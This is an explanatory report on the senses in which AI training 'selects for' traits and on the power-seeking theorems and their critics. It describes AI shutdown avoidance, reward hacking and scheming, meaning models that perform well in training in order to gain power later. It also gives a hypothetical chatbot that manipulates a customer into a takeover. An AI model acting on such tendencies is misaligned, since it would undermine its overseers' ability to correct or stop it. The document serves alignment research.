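# What "training selects for" means: optimal policies, loss minima and local gradients

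## Three things "training selects for" can mean

People who forecast the behaviour of AI systems often write that training "selects for" a trait, such as honesty, speed, the pursuit of reward or a habit of keeping options open. The phrase comes from biology, where selection acts on a population whose members leave different numbers of descendants. Most AI training has no population and instead changes a single network slightly, many times, so that its outputs score better. Anyone who says that training selects for a trait therefore has to explain the claim in terms of scores and changes to the network, and there are several ways to do so.

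The claim that training selects for a trait has three common meanings. It can mean that the best possible behaviour, by the standard that training applies, has the trait, that the networks with the best attainable training score have it, or that the next small change to the network will strengthen it. Two people can therefore agree that training selects for a trait and still expect quite different systems to result.

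Even careful work can easily mix these meanings. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined whether advanced systems will perform well in training in order to gain power later, which he calls scheming. He gave one chapter to arguments about the path that training takes and another to arguments about the final properties of the network. That is close to the distinction needed here, though he uses "selection" and "selection pressures" throughout. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), an essay on the motives that training is likely to produce, first defines selection in terms of process, so that a pattern of computation "is selected" when it gains influence over the system's actions. A few paragraphs later, it ranks motives by whether any other motive would earn more reward, which concerns the optimum. The essay also says that many current models probably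 finish training without certain reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended) that are "in theory selected for", because the models never tried them. Training selected for those hacks in the sense that the best-scoring behaviour includes them, but not in the sense that the updates strengthened them.

### Policies, returns, parameters and gradients

The usual formal setting is reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives numerical rewards and changes so as to receive more. Theorists model this as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns a number to each step. The *policy* gives the probability that the system takes each action in each state. The *return* is the total reward over time. Theorists usually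 discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t.

J(π) is the average return of a policy π over episodes that begin in training's starting states. A policy that maximises J is the best one for the training task. An *optimal* policy is usually defined more strictly, as one that is best from every starting state at once. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) recalls a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that such a policy exists in any finite process of this kind. It makes the best choice in every state, including states that training never reaches.

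A modern AI system computes its policy with a neural network instead of storing it state by state. The policy depends on the network's *parameters*, which are the adjustable numbers inside the network. θ denotes the full list of parameters, and π_θ denotes the policy the network computes with them. The *loss* is the number that training reduces. In reinforcement learning, it can be minus the return, L(θ) = −J(π_θ), so lower loss means higher return. Other kinds of training use other losses. For example, the first stage of training a language model penalises poor predictions of the next piece of text. Each stage starts from a setting of the parameters called its *initialisation*, which may be random or the result of an earlier stage.

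The *gradient* of J is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, each of which tells how fast the return would change if that parameter moved a little and the others stayed put. Gradient ascent on the return (equivalently, gradient descent on the loss) repeats one step:

θ_new = θ + η ∇J(θ)

Here ∇J(θ) is the gradient and η is the step size, a small positive number. Real training estimates the gradient from a sample of episodes or data, and methods that do this are called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A Stanford (2026) lecture explains that, intuitively, policy gradients make actions from high-reward episodes more likely and those from negative-reward episodes less likely.

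An exact formula makes this more precise. Suppose that the policy has a separate parameter θ_{s,a} for each action a in each state s, and turns these scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates the scores and scales them to sum to one. Agarwal and colleagues derive the slope for each parameter:

∂J/∂θ_{s,a} = (1/(1−γ)) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a)

The factor d(s) is the discounted share of time the current policy spends in state s, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a there. The last factor, A(s,a), is the *advantage*, which is how much better it is to take a once and then follow the current policy than to follow the current policy from the start.

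If the current policy never reaches a state, d(s) = 0 and that state's parameters do not change, however bad the behaviour there may be. The advantage measures an action by what the *current* policy would do afterwards, so an action that makes an excellent outcome possible gets a low advantage if that policy would then fail to reach it.

### The readings stated formally

Let X be a number that measures the trait and depends on the policy. For a disposition to wait, X can be the probability of waiting in some state.

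On the **optimal-policy reading**, "training selects for X" means that optimal policies have X. More precisely, every policy in Π* scores high on X, where Π* is the set of policies that no other policy beats from any state, for a given reward function and discount rate. The claim doesn't depend on parameters, step sizes or starting points. This reading attracts theorists because they can settle the claim by solving the decision problem on paper. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) develops a formal theory of this type, in which optimal policies tend to make a choice if that choice is best under most reward functions. The paper leaves the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work.

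On the **loss-minima reading**, "training selects for X" is a claim about parameters. Let Θ* be the set of all θ at which L(θ) takes its lowest attainable value. The claim is then that the policies π_θ with θ in Θ* have X. This can mean all of these policies or most of them. Θ* usually has infinitely many members, so "most" makes sense only once someone has chosen a way to measure the relative size of its subsets. A third version says that the most accessible minima, those that training would actually find, have X, so it depends partly on the training process.

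With softmax probabilities, the lowest loss may not be attainable. As Agarwal and colleagues point out, a policy that always picks the same action in a given state requires infinite parameter values, so training can keep approaching the optimum without ever reaching it. In such cases we have to speak of parameters whose loss is within some small margin of the optimum.

On the **local-gradient reading**, the claim concerns one step from one place. Training at θ selects for X if the update from θ increases X. For a small step the change is approximately

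ΔX ≈ η ∇X(θ) · ∇J(θ)

so its sign is the sign of the dot product of two gradients, that of the trait and that of the return. If the direction that raises the return also raises X, training at θ selects for X. The answer may reverse at some other θ. Carlsmith, in *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*, a chapter of his report, has something like this in mind when he explains what he means by a change that SGD "prefers". The expression stands in for the change that SGD will in fact make, and he identifies that roughly with the direction of the steepest gradient in the reward landscape. He adds that SGD does not get to hop to a distant goal that would earn the maximum reward. It has to move there through small changes, each of which has to register as an improvement.

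All three readings of "training selects for" are legitimate. The phrase can mean that the optimal policy has a trait, that many of the solutions that fit the training data have it, or that the trait increases from one checkpoint to the next. Errors arise when someone proves a result under one reading and uses it to make a prediction under another.

### The waiting game

Turner has explained the power-seeking theory with a small game whose layout is enough to distinguish the three meanings. The agent first either takes a piece of candy, which ends the game, or waits. If it waits, it then takes a chocolate bar or hugs a friend, and either choice ends the game. The payoffs and calculations below are this report's own illustration. Candy is worth 0.6, chocolate 1 and the hug 0, with no discounting.

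Let p be the probability that the agent waits, and q the probability that it takes the chocolate if it has waited. The average return is

J = 0.6(1 − p) + pq

The largest possible value is 1, at p = q = 1. So the optimal policy waits, every time, and on the optimal-policy reading training on this game selects for waiting. (The result does not lean heavily on these payoffs. Two of the three endings lie behind the wait, so most ways of handing out rewards favour it.)

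The loss-minima reading gives the same answer. If p and q are themselves the parameters, the loss has exactly one minimum, at p = q = 1, where the agent always waits. But training can also settle at other points. Suppose that p = 0 and q is below 0.6, so that the agent always takes the candy and, if it ever did wait, would choose the hug more than 40% of the time. The return is 0.6. Waiting slightly more often lowers it, and a slightly better choice after waiting changes nothing, because the agent never gets to make that choice. No small adjustment helps, although a return of 1 is available. These points are not minima as defined here, because their loss is not the lowest anywhere. People do sometimes use "minimum" for any point where training might settle, though, and on that usage the answer would change. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that the return need not be a concave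 function of the parameters, even when the policy has a separate parameter for every action in every state, so the standard guarantees for maximizing concave functions do not apply.

For the local-gradient reading we need a starting point. Take an agent that waits half the time but, having waited, takes the chocolate only one time in ten: p = 0.5 and q = 0.1. The slopes are

dJ/dp = q − 0.6 = −0.5

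dJ/dq = p = 0.5

At this point in training, the gradient update selects against waiting, even though the optimal policy is to wait. An agent that waits and then mostly picks the hug earns 0.1 on average, whereas the candy would have earned 0.6, so waiting less raises the return.

What happens next depends on how training moves p and q. Let each be a logistic function of its own parameter, p = 1/(1 + e^(−a)) and q = 1/(1 + e^(−b)), which is the two-action version of the softmax, and let training follow the exact gradient in very small steps. The rates of change are

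da/dt = p(1 − p)(q − 0.6)

db/dt = p q(1 − q)

The factor p in the second line is the visit frequency from the general formula: the agent learns about the choice after waiting only as often as it waits. Dividing the first line by the second, and using 1/(1 − p) = 1 + e^a, separates the variables:

(1 + e^a) da = [(q − 0.6)/(q(1 − q))] db

The left side integrates to a + e^a. The bracketed expression on the right equals 0.4e^b − 0.2 − 0.6e^(−b), which integrates to 0.4e^b − 0.2b + 0.6e^(−b). The two integrals therefore change by the same amount along the whole path.

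At the start a = 0 and b = ln(1/9) ≈ −2.197, so the left integral is 1 and the right integral is about 5.884. The push away from waiting lasts until q reaches 0.6, where b = ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 and the right integral has dropped by about 4.965, to 0.919. The left integral must drop by the same amount, to −3.965. Solving a + e^a = −3.965 gives a ≈ −3.98, or p ≈ 0.018. So when the agent has learned enough about chocolate for waiting to be worthwhile, it waits in about 1.8% of episodes, and p starts to recover only from that point.

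With a step size of 1, the first update lowers p from 50% to about 46.9% and raises q from 10% to about 10.4%, while the return rises from 0.35 to about 0.37. The lowest value of p comes after roughly 300 updates. If p had stayed at one half, q would have passed 0.6 after about 30 updates; the rest of the delay occurs because the agent avoids the state where it had something to learn. Getting p back to 50% takes several hundred more updates, and by then q is about 94%. With exact gradients and unlimited time, both probabilities go to 1.

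Someone who stopped this run after 300 updates would find a system that hardly ever waits, and might conclude that training selects for grabbing the candy. Someone who let it run long enough would conclude that training selects for waiting. On the local-gradient reading, both are right, but about different parts of the run.

Exact gradients also make the recovery look easier than it would be with sampled ones. At the low point, only about one episode in 55 reaches the second choice, so a method that estimates its gradient from sampled episodes has little data to work with. The problem is far worse if q starts at 0.01 instead of 0.1, because p then falls to about 4 × 10^(−26) before it rises. With exact gradients the policy would still eventually return to waiting, but no training run of realistic length would sample another wait.

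The same pattern appears outside the toy example. A Stanford (2025) lecture on policy gradients describes a simulated humanoid robot whose reward is its forward velocity, which will encourage the policy to fall forward rather than take a step. Early updates presumably favour falling because it gives a robot that cannot yet walk some forward velocity, regardless of what the best gait would be. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a case even closer to the waiting game. A system is caught at a crude reward hack a few times early on, learns to avoid that kind of behaviour, and so never finds the subtle version that would have earned more reward. By the essay's own account, its model will not help much to predict motives if training often depends on its own history in this way.

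### A starting state that training never uses

So far the optimal-policy and loss-minima readings have had the same implications, but they differ once the system can encounter situations that training did not cover. Most forecasts about AI concern such situations.

Suppose we add a second starting state to the game, where the agent can also take candy for 0.6 or wait, which leads to the same choice between chocolate and hug. Training episodes never start in this state, and no action leads to it. If u is the probability that the agent waits there, the training return is still J = 0.6(1 − p) + pq, which does not depend on u.

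A policy that is optimal in every state has u = 1. With the chocolate available, waiting beats the candy in the second state just as it does in the first, and the optimal-policy reading makes no allowance for where training happened to go. (A weaker version of the reading, which asks only for the largest J, has nothing to say about u. Writers who appeal to "the optimal policy" should say which they mean.)

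The loss minima now form a line on which p = q = 1 and u takes any value from 0 to 1. They include an agent that waits in the second state, an agent that never does, and every mixture of the two. "All minima wait" is therefore false, and "most minima wait" has no definite truth value until we choose how to weight different parts of the line. If we weight all values of u equally, half the line lies above u = 1/2, so neither answer has a majority. But the game gives us no reason to choose equal weights, and a different weighting could give either answer a majority.

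The gradient has no component along u, because dJ/du = 0. If the second state has its own parameter, training doesn't change the behaviour there. An agent that starts with a 20% chance of waiting in the second state still has a 20% chance after any number of updates. On the local-gradient reading, training selects neither for nor against waiting there, and the initialisation alone determines the probability of waiting.

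A network usually uses the same parameters to respond to many inputs, so an update that changes its response to one input also affects its responses to others. In a crude model of this, the score for waiting in the second state is c + ka, where a is the trained parameter from the first state, c is a constant, and k sets the strength and direction of the link between the two states. As long as a is the only part of that score that changes, each update moves u in the direction of k(q − 0.6).

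With k = 1 and c = 0, the second state copies the first, so u falls to 1.8% and climbs back along with p. With k = −1, u rises to about 98% during the slump in p, then falls towards zero as training approaches the optimum. The link also changes the loss minima. If k is positive, every parameter setting close enough to the lowest loss gives a policy that waits in both states. If k is negative, every such setting gives a policy that waits in the first state and takes the candy in the second, and no setting gives the policy that is optimal everywhere. With k = 0, the whole line of minima remains. A forecaster who knows only the payoffs can't tell which case applies, because k is a property of the network.

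Arguments about the motives of advanced AI have much the same structure. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) describes three kinds of system that could all earn the maximum reward in training. One pursues reward or something close to it. Another schemes, performing well to gain influence that will later serve some long-term goal. A third has a collection of narrower drives that together happen to produce the right behaviour on the training tasks. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that these motives produce the same behaviour during training (a footnote adds the assumption that the optimum is unique) but may lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. In terms of the game, they agree on p and q and differ on u. The claim that training selects for maximum reward doesn't distinguish between them, so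 the 2025 essay has to use other considerations, such as simplicity, speed and the influence of earlier training on text, to judge which is more likely.

### Facts that would bring the readings together

The three readings are equivalent under some conditions, and an argument that moves from one reading to another implicitly depends on those conditions.

For an optimal policy to be a minimum of the loss, the network has to be able to compute it, and the loss has to rank policies as the return does. Both conditions held in the waiting game at its trained start, but either can fail. Practitioners often add a term to the loss that keeps the system from becoming too certain of its actions, so that it continues to explore. Agarwal and colleagues analyse one such term, which grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. With that term, every minimum of the loss leaves some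 chance of taking the candy, so the optimal policy is not a minimum, though the minima are close to it if the penalty is weak enough.

That step also depends on coverage. If training began even one episode in a thousand from the second state, J would contain u, and every minimum would have u = 1. Without this coverage, shared parameters can have the same effect if they link the states in the right direction, but one would have to show this for the network in question.

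The local-gradient reading agrees with the other two most simply when the sign of the update never changes. If the agent had started with q above 0.6, every update would have favoured waiting, and there would have been no slump. If the sign does change, training has to run long enough and explore well enough for the early detour not to matter. Carlsmith describes a strong version of this possibility, in which SGD in effect compares whole classes of model and, because the space has so many dimensions, always finds some route to the class it favours. Enough training would then end in the same place whatever the path. He does not claim that this is true, and for the chapter in question he assumes that the order in which SGD builds models can have a lasting effect.

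In the waiting game, the payoffs alone determine what is optimal. Predicting what a trained agent will do also requires the initial value of q, the number of updates, how training samples episodes and, for the second state, c and k.

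## The optimal-policy reading and the power-seeking theorems

Finding the optimal policy in the waiting game requires only the game's layout and payoffs. The power-seeking theorems start from the layout alone and describe what optimal policies tend to do across many possible reward functions. They are the strongest argument for predicting an AI system's behaviour from what would be optimal.

The theorems formalise instrumental convergence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some means, such as survival and access to resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sceptics replied that this attributes human drives to machines. In 2019, for example, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador wrote that AI never had to evolve and therefore has no survival instinct. Turner and colleagues tried to avoid relying on drives or instincts by arguing that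 the tendency comes from the structure of the decision problem, meaning which states an agent can reach from which others.

Early versions of their paper, beginning in 2019, assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The version published in 2021 replaced that assumption with a way of counting reward functions, and several objections to the theorems are about this counting method.

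### Optimality without a reward function

The theory begins with a finite Markov decision process that has no reward function, only states, actions and the probabilities of moving between states.

In this form the waiting game has five states: start, candy, wait, chocolate and hug. An agent that enters one of the three endings now stays there forever and collects its reward at every step, instead of receiving a single payoff. The wait state also has a reward, but the agent collects it only once, on its way through.

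The next ingredient is a probability distribution over reward functions, which can represent an observer's uncertainty about what the agent is optimising. The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that a reward function drawn from this distribution makes the action part of an optimal policy. Suppose that each state's reward is an independent draw, uniform between 0 and 1. Call the reward for candy C and the reward for waiting W, and let M be the larger of the rewards for chocolate and the hug. After dividing both returns by the same factor, and leaving out the reward of the start state, which the agent gets either way, the comparison at the start is between

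candy: C

waiting: (1 − γ)W + γM

A uniform draw C falls below a number z with probability z. The probability that waiting is optimal is therefore just the average value of the second line. W averages 1/2 and M, the larger of two uniform draws, averages 2/3, so

P(waiting is optimal) = (1 − γ)/2 + 2γ/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

When the discount rate is near 0, only the next step matters, and waiting is no more likely to be optimal than taking the candy. As the discount rate nears 1, the probability that waiting is optimal rises to 2/3, because nearly all of the return then comes from the state in which the agent ends up. Each of the three end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent can reach two of them only by waiting.

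### POWER

So far the word "power" has not come into it. Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve goals in general, and write their measure of it in capitals to keep it apart from the everyday notion. The POWER of a state is the return that an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over reward functions and rescaled:

POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] · average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

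V*(s, γ) is the best return available from state s for a given reward function R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

With uniformly distributed rewards, candy has a POWER of 1/2, because the agent has no choices left there and gets that state's reward, which is 1/2 on average. The wait state has a POWER of 2/3, because the agent can pick the better of two lasting options. At the start, POWER depends on the discount rate. It is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0. When γ is near 1, it is close to 3/4, because a patient agent in effect chooses among all three endings.

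An action *seeks* more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. Waiting seeks more POWER than candy at every discount rate.

Under this definition, power-seeking depends on a comparison between actions at a particular state, and the result can change with the agent's discount factor γ. Suppose one state leads, after an idle step, to a choice among three lasting options, while another offers two lasting options immediately. With uniform rewards, the first has a POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has 2/3, so the first has more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. A policy can also gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next, which Turner and colleagues compare to a consumer earning money in order to spend it.

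Counting the states that an agent can reach would be a simpler measure, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that can pass through a good state once from one that can stay there and so has more control. Empowerment, an existing measure, uses information theory to quantify how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes some number of steps later. The choice of that number is arbitrary, and Turner and colleagues show a small environment in which the value of empowerment depends on whether the number is odd or even.

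POWER assumes that the agent can find the best policy for every reward function, a problem the paper discusses in an appendix. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we would not usually say that a person has the power to win the lottery. In the paper's example, an agent first goes left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one lasting state and half to another. On the right there are three lasting states, but two of them each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). Going right seeks more POWER, and with independent and identically distributed rewards and a discount rate near 1, it is also optimal for three reward functions in five. Yet an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice the left offers it more choice. The paper also defines a variant of POWER that uses the best policy the agent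 knows about, and by that measure going left is the power-seeking action.

### One vote for each permutation

The rewards in a real task are unlikely to be independent draws, so the 2021 version starts from any reward function and considers every function produced by permuting which states get which rewards. This set is the reward function's *orbit*. One action "tends" to be optimal compared with another if, for every reward function, at least as many members of its orbit favour the first action as favour the second.

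The payoffs used earlier for the waiting game were 0.6 for candy, 1 for chocolate and 0 for the hug. Three different rewards can go to the three endings in six ways. With a discount rate close enough to 1, the votes are:

| Candy | Chocolate | Hug | Optimal first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0 | wait |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 | wait |
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | wait |
| 0 | 0.6 | 1 | wait |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | candy |
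| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | candy |

Waiting is optimal for four of the six reward functions. The full orbit also permutes the rewards of the start and wait states, which gives 120 reward functions if all five rewards differ. The proportion doesn't change, since candy is still optimal only when it has the highest reward of the three endings, which happens in 40 of the 120 cases.

The majority follows from a pairing argument. If a reward function favours candy, swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate produces a function that favours waiting, because chocolate now has the highest reward. The swap turns different functions into different functions, so at least as many functions favour waiting as favour candy. Swapping candy with the hug instead produces a second set of functions that favour waiting, which is why the margin here is two to one.

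The formal definition of the orbit covers distributions over reward functions, with a single known reward function as a special case. If all states' rewards are independent draws from one distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the orbit has one member. "Tends to be optimal" then means "has at least as high an optimality probability". The calculation with uniform rewards is therefore another special case of the same theory.

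The paper's main result for patient agents, theorem 6.13, covers agents that maximise their long-run average reward per step. For such an agent, only the long-run share of time spent in each state matters, and each option it can settle into corresponds to one set of shares. Let D and D′ be two sets of these options. If some relabelling of the states turns D′ into part of D, and the options in D and D′ share no states with the agent's remaining options, then settling into D tends to be optimal compared with settling into D′. In the waiting game, D contains chocolate and the hug, while D′ contains only candy.

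Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent stays for ever. Optimal policies of this kind tend not to end up in any particular such state if others are available. Theorists often represent shutdown as such a state, so the corollary implies that these policies tend to avoid being shut down.

An early version of the paper calculates how often optimal policies avoid shutdown in a small grid from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. The grid has eleven states, and the agent can remain in any of them. If one state represents shutdown and rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, shutdown has the highest reward with probability 1/11. Policies that are optimal at discount rates close enough to 1 avoid it for the other 10/11 of reward functions. This holds even if preventing shutdown takes some complicated action, because a patient enough agent can ignore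 any finite delay. Adding more states where the agent can remain brings the fraction of reward functions for which these policies avoid shutdown closer to 1.

A related result holds for every discount rate, but its condition is harder to satisfy. One action has to make available a relabelled copy of everything the other does, including the states along the way as well as the endings. In the paper's main illustration, an agent can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter one on the right. Each room contains two states that the agent can move between, and it can stay in either state on the right but only one on the left. The right room therefore offers a relabelled copy of everything that can happen on the left. Going right tends to be optimal compared with going left, and going left compared with shutting down, however impatient the agent is.

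### When the more powerful action is less likely to be optimal

Optimal policies do not seek power by definition, and Turner and colleagues give counterexamples. "Optimal policies seek power" is therefore an inaccurate summary of these results.

In one of them, from an early version of the paper, the agent can go up to a state where it stays forever. It can also go right, through two intermediate states, and then choose between two states where it would also stay forever. Going right seeks more POWER because going up leaves the agent with no choices. Turner and colleagues report that if rewards tend to be high, so that the probability of a reward below x is x² instead of x, going up is optimal with a probability of about 91% at a discount rate of 0.12.

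They are right that going up is more likely to be optimal, but the figure of 91% can't be correct for this environment. On the scale used above, going up is worth a single draw from the distribution. At a discount rate of 0.12, going right is worth 0.88A + 0.1056B + 0.0144M, where A and B are the rewards of the intermediate states and M is the larger of the last two rewards. If going right is worth z, going up beats it with probability 1 − z². The average of z is at least 2/3, so the average of z² is at least 4/9, and the probability that going up is better can't exceed 5/9 at any discount rate. At 0.12, it is about 51%.

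The less powerful action therefore has a slight advantage in this example. This is because a single draw from a distribution that leans towards high values often comes out very high, while an average of several draws seldom does. POWER also differs only slightly, at about 0.683 after going right and 0.667 after going up.

The 2021 version contains a cleaner counterexample, with uniform rewards and a discount rate of 1. One action leads to a state with access to three lasting options and a POWER of 3/4. The other leads to a state with access to only two of the three and a POWER of 2/3, but the agent reaches those two more directly through this state. Each of the three options is best for a third of reward functions, so the more powerful action is optimal with probability 1/3 and the less powerful one with probability 2/3.

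Theorem 6.13 counts the lasting options that an action leads to, and its conditions rule out this sort of overlap. Applying it to a real situation requires knowing which outcomes the agent could reach only by taking that action. For instance, an agent that can acquire resources now or later may have no reason to do so now.

### The case for starting at the optimum

Early on, Turner defended studying optimal policies by arguing that one should understand the simpler case first. To prove things about partly trained agents, one would have to specify the network's architecture, the training method and the length of training, and the results might not hold for other set-ups.

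Safety is another reason for this order of work. If optimal policies for most goals would resist shutdown, a developer who expects a trained system to accept it is relying on something that the theorems leave out. Training may stop well short of the optimum, or the reward function may be one of the exceptions. The developer ought to know which, particularly if the next round of training is meant to get closer to the optimum. Turner compared the situation to having good formal reasons to think that typing random strings usually makes one's computer explode. Someone in that position would want to find out what causes the explosions before typing a thesis, even though a thesis isn't a random string.

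The comparison supports caution more than it supports a forecast, because it doesn't establish that a thesis resembles a random string in the relevant way. But it does explain why a result about idealised agents and arbitrary goals might interest someone who will build neither. Turner and colleagues cautioned that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the theorems do not prove that a superintelligent agent will seek power. Turner later doubted that the optimal-policy reading was a sound basis for forecasts, and later theorems did not require optimality. But several objections apply even to an optimal agent.

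### Designers do not draw rewards at random

The theorem counts every permutation equally, but people who write reward functions are more likely to choose some permutations than others. Suppose the designer of the waiting game wants an agent that takes the candy. The designer gives candy the highest reward nine times in ten, and the mistakes are spread over the four permutations, out of six, that favour waiting. The optimal policy then waits only one time in ten. The theorem is still true, but its two-thirds majority doesn't predict how often this designer's agents will wait.

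David Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, a working paper in philosophy, calls this assumption designer neutrality. He argues that we want to know what is likely to happen given the choices that human designers will make. A result about what would happen if designers exercised no judgement shows at most that they should exercise some. Choosing a good reward function may well be hard, but that claim requires a separate argument.

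Thorstad (2026) develops the point in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, with an example about himself. He would mildly value helping an old lady across the street and would very much disvalue robbing her. Swapping the two values gives a person who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to his options quickly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but the probability that he would have turned out a criminal hardly changes. He thinks the same holds for an intelligent agent that can learn values and that developers have trained in reasonably well-chosen environments.

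Turner and colleagues had anticipated part of this. In an early version of their paper, they conceded that a sufficiently tailored distribution of rewards could make any action generally useful, and that power-seeking might rarely be optimal for more plausible goals. They doubted the second possibility, because an agent rewarded for cleaning a room, making coffee or creating a vaccine collects no further reward once someone switches it off.

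This argument is better than the vote, but it is a different argument. It relies on the fact that the rewards people would actually write are rewards for work, which requires a functioning agent, and it doesn't use permutations. Its conclusion is also narrower. It supports avoiding shutdown when reward accumulates for as long as the agent keeps working, but it doesn't show that acquiring ever more resources would be optimal for an agent rewarded for making coffee.

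The same early version also notes how hard it is to specify rewards correctly, and cites a bound on the loss from small errors. If the reward function is within ε of the ideal one at every state, the agent may lose up to 2ε/(1 − γ) of return. This bound grows without limit as γ approaches 1, but the largest possible return grows at the same rate, so the loss per step never exceeds 2ε. A reward function can do real damage when it is badly wrong about some states, such as when it gives an ordinary score to a disaster its designer never thought of. Whether errors of that kind favour power-seeking depends on which mistakes people make, and counting how many permutations of a reward function favour it reveals little about that.

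### How the description of states changes the count

Another objection, raised in online discussion of the theorems, concerns what a state should include. Suppose the agent in the waiting game always has two buttons. At the start they select "candy" and "wait", after waiting they select "chocolate" and "hug", and in a lasting state they do nothing. Then suppose each state also includes a log of every button the agent has pressed.

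The log has no effect on anything else in the game. But candy followed by the left button is now a different state from candy followed by the right button, and a reward function can assign them different rewards. Taking candy and waiting now each lead to two possible states after another press, four after the next, and so on for as long as the log runs. If the reward for each of these states is drawn independently from the same distribution, waiting and candy are equally likely to be optimal at any discount rate, so the two-thirds majority disappears. Every state at the same point in the log also has the same POWER.

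The critic argued that a log shouldn't matter that much. If patient agents tend to wait in the original game, adding an inert record of their actions can hardly remove the tendency. Real environments are also full of records. A security camera in the agent's room would have the same effect as a log, because its recording is part of the state of the world.

Turner accepted the mathematics. He replied that most reward functions in the logged game do not favour any particular kind of action, because most of them depend on the agent's history, and a reward function that can depend on history can directly reward any sequence of actions. The logged game still includes the original game's reward functions, which ignore the log, and two thirds of those still favour waiting. Because the goals people would want to give an agent have a good deal of structure, he still expected instrumental convergence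 in practice, perhaps under a distribution that gives more weight to simpler reward functions.

The critic had also suggested weighting reward functions by simplicity, or by how likely we are to meet an AI system that pursues them, so the two positions ended up close. But under this reply, the tendency no longer comes from the structure of the environment alone. The buttons, sweets and friends are the same in both games, and whether "most" reward functions favour waiting depends on which ones we count. Thorstad's complaint about designers raises the same problem, since in both cases we need some reason to think that the goals of actual systems resemble the ones we count.

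This matters greatly for a chatbot, the example that began the discussion. If the state is all the text so far, it already records everything the chatbot has written. Turner held that optimal policies in that setting do not generally tend to write strings that lead to humanity's disempowerment. The critic answered that a particular reward function could still favour doing so. A chatbot rewarded according to its customers' payments might do best by manipulating a customer into starting a takeover of the world's computers, if any string could achieve this. So even if such strings are not optimal for a majority of reward functions, the one the developer has chosen may still be unsafe.

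Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion by changing the environment instead of the description. In the two-room example, he replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it, and the states represent harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of everything either room offers, so by the same theorem, optimal policies tend to enter Dreamland.

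If the waiting game had a shop with ten different sweets in place of the candy, and each sweet were a lasting state, the game would have twelve endings. The agent could reach only two of them by waiting. With independent and identically distributed rewards and a discount rate near 1, the proportion of reward functions for which waiting is optimal would fall from 2/3 to 1/6.

Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with a dilemma. They can accept that agents would go to Dreamland, in which case developers could deal with the threat by telling their agents about it. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them similarly. He has some sympathy for the second answer, but it undermines the original argument about shutdown, which depended on shutdown being one state among many. The number of states matters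 little if an agent might be indifferent between most of them.

A defender can reply that the count was always meant to apply to outcomes that differ in ways relevant to the goals. On that view, a hundred kinds of sheep-counting amount to little more than one option, while a world with a vaccine and a world without one are two. This correction is sensible, but it again requires knowing the goals.

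The number of shutdown states can be adjusted in a similar way. If a state describes the whole world, there is a different shutdown state for each condition in which an agent could leave the world before it is switched off. An agent that makes the vaccine and then accepts shutdown ends in a different state from one that accepts shutdown at once. Optimal policies may still tend to avoid any particular shutdown state, but it no longer follows that they tend to avoid all of them.

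### From keeping options open to taking over

Even if these objections all fail and optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown, arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe require more. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often conflate. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help achieve a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the claim that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

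To illustrate the gap between the first two, he says that money would help with many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. This point has less force against the theorems than against looser arguments, because what is optimal for an agent depends on everything its reward function includes. If the function gives enough weight to fairness, robbing the bank is not optimal, however useful the money would be. A theorem about what is optimal for most reward functions therefore already concerns what an optimal agent would do all things considered, and so goes beyond Goal Realization.

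The third claim is much further from what the theorems directly support, which is that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown. Thorstad considers this a different premise from the one the catastrophic argument needs. If a system were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would explain why people could not easily stop it, but not why it had started trying.

Turner and colleagues made that connection by conjecturing that, at discount rates near 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents in the environment. They described this as an extrapolation from their results and did not argue for it at length.

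Thorstad considers two such arguments. One is that the agent will take all the resources it can get because resources keep options open and prevent people from closing them off. In response, he cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose formal work also finds that superintelligent agents may favour keeping options open. Gallow argues that disempowering humanity might close options as well as open them, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. A preference for having options is also weaker than a preference for making them as secure as possible. And many people value their options but would not cause a disaster to preserve them.

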